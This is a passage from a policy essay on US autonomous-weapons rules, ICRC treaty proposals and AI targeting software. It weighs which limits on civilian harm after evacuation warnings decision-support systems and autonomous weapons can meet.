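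Officials and analysts disagree about what the directive requires. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that the phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. Developers had to pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. CSIS was writing before the 2023 revision, but according to Breaking Defense, that revision added a flowchart and a working group and imposed no major new limits. The official may have been describing practice, since Just Security reads the policy to mean that the military currently authorises no fully autonomous offensive weapons.

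Outsiders can't easily check which weapons go through the senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that none had yet needed it, and the department has revealed little since, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) urged limits on waivers and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has flown armed drones.

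The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon may be the part of its policy that matters most to people in an evacuated town. A weapon is semi-autonomous only if it attacks "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. Just Security infers that "any hostile soldier" would be too broad, but notes that the Pentagon has never made clear how tightly bounded a group has to be. If an operator could select "everyone still moving in the warned district" as a group, a drone that hunted them would count as semi-autonomous and could avoid the senior review. The examples suggest that this reading is wrong, but the update should rule it out explicitly.

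On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and required a yearly review afterwards. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the 2023 version, saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, according to Breaking Defense. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried, and asked Hegseth in a letter what would reduce the risks if a rushed revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Later that month, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, reported that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority.

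These texts focus on the weapon, but most of the assumptions about who stayed enter earlier, in the software that supplies its targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain, from software to weapon, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon did so, the directive's testing rules could apply to an American system like Lavender.

### Which limits could an autonomous weapon meet?

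The six limits suit decision-support systems, because a person is there to supply what the software lacks. An autonomous weapon could meet only some of the limits on its own.

| Limit | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Never score staying against an individual | Can meet it | Can meet it, if developers leave the sign out |
| Local base rate, planned for its civilian end | Can meet it | No: people have to gather the evidence for each area |
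| High estimate of occupants | Can meet it; an officer can lower it after a check | Can carry a fixed figure, but can't weigh it against the value of a target |
| Recent observation of the building | Can meet it, if drones or soldiers are available | Can watch a street, but can't question neighbours |
| Tests on the people it will meet | Can meet it | Can meet it before launch |
| Comparison after strikes | Can meet it, if investigators have access | No: people have to investigate and withdraw it |

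A commander could do the missing work before launch by setting the base rate and having someone check the buildings. That would work for an hour in one street, but it fails as the weapon operates for longer and over a larger area. The user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" its specific targets, according to the ICRC (2021), so the commander would not know which houses to check. An army can avoid this problem by having a person make the final decision to attack. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made that decision.

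ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons, restrict the rest and give people extra protection. Its ban on using these weapons against people would remove the need for a base rate, because the weapons would no longer have to identify fighters. Israel's Harpy drone, which has been in use since the early 1990s and finds and attacks radar transmitters, illustrates the question that would remain. Hardly any civilians operate air-defence radar, so who has left the town makes little difference to identifying the target, but it still matters how many people live in the building the radar stands on.

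In 2021 the ICRC suggested several restrictions on autonomous weapons, including using them only where no civilians are present. That is sensible for a minefield at sea or an empty desert. It could backfire in a town after an evacuation warning, because a commander might declare the town free of civilians when some remain. The rule would need to state that a warning is not evidence that civilians have left.

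The ban would be a real military disadvantage, because a drone that may not attack people by itself cannot attack the infantry below once jamming cuts its link to the pilot. That gives Russia a reason to reject the ban. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a drone that can find, choose and attack targets without a radio link, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security. If that is right, such a weapon is already in use in a war where tens of thousands of civilians, most of them older, live near the front.

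### Disguise, speed and tired soldiers

Fighters do pose as civilians, as American officers feared they would at Fallujah. An armed group that learned that sticks and wheelchairs lower a person's score would have a reason to use them. The limits will sometimes let this work. They don't protect a man in a wheelchair who fires a rocket, because a soldier or a system can act on the firing whatever he looks like. They do rule out treating the disguise as so common that every real wheelchair user becomes a suspect. If a town has 500 civilian wheelchair users and 20 fighters copy them, 96 percent of the people in wheelchairs are still civilians.

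The objection about speed is strong for some targets and weak for others. A rocket launcher may be gone in five minutes, so a rule that requires two sources and a fresh look inside nearby houses could mean never hitting one. But a junior militant who sleeps at home will probably be there next week. The limits would mostly delay planned attacks of that kind, where an army usually chooses the moment. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may already move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If so, an army that insists on speed will in practice give up checking.

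Soldiers under fire need a different rule, which creates the worst gap in these proposals. Iraqi troops pinned down by snipers could not wait for interviews with people who had fled, and an exception for such cases would have covered the strike in al-Jadida. The exception should therefore suspend only the checks that take time. The officer would still have to start from a high estimate of occupants and ask for the smallest weapon that could stop the shooting. These requirements would have put some Iraqi soldiers at greater risk, and they might not have saved the families, since the explosives stored in the house did most of the damage. But protecting civilians doesn't always conflict with protecting troops. Officials on the Joint Staff and at the commands told the Inspector General that dropping the American programme increased the risk to US personnel and their missions.

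Software may plausibly make fewer mistakes than an exhausted 20-year-old who lost a friend yesterday. An army can find out by giving the same few hundred recorded cases, with known answers, to the software and to soldiers at the end of a night shift. Most of the limits apply to people as well. A soldier who believes that only the enemy stayed behind is using a base rate of one hundred percent, and should have to justify it too. If software does better on people carrying sticks and families in basements, the tests and the counts after strikes will show it, and the army will have good grounds for relying on it. Until then, its lack of fatigue is no reason to skip the tests and counts, because software with a wrong assumption about who stayed will keep making the same mistake.
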